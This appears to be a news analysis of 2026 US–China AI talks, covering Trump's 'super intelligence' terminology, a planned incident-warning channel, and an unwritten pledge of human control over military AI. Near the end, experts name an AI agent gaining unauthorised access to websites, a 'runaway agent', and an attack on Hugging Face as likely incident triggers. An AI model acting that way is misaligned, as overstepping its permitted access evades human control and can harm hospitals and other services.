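According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither accepted the term nor contradicted Trump. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could keep discussing the question as the technology developed. Two days later,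 a ministry spokesman still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Despite using different names, the governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Each could use its own term at home. Diplomats often settle disagreements this way, and it works as long as both sides mean the same thing.

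Specialists use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, but Trump uses it for AI in general. According to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake.

The difference became more important in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both leaders agreed "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If "SI" means all AI, the agreement covers software that armies already use. If it means superintelligence in the specialists' sense, the agreement may cover nothing that exists yet. The administration evidently intends the wider meaning,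 but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so the meaning can't be checked against a text. "Major" is also undefined. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports Xi's position that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is broader and even harder to check.

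The same confusion could affect American lawmakers. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence" when she reposted an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned that humanity could lose control of the technology. As specialists use the term, the ban would cover a kind of system that companies might build in future, but as the president uses it, the ban would cover AI. VOA now writes "SI" and tells readers this is commonly known as AI.

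The incident channel will need a more precise label than either government has offered. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's description but might not have been harmful enough to qualify under Chan's.

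The United States and China had set 27 November for their next round of talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When Trump was asked what the minimum safeguards he had discussed with Xi would involve, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. California's law would give the negotiators a starting point, but most of its deadlines are too long for this purpose. If a company had 15 days to report a runaway agent, Beijing could decide that the incident was an attack before Washington was able to explain it.
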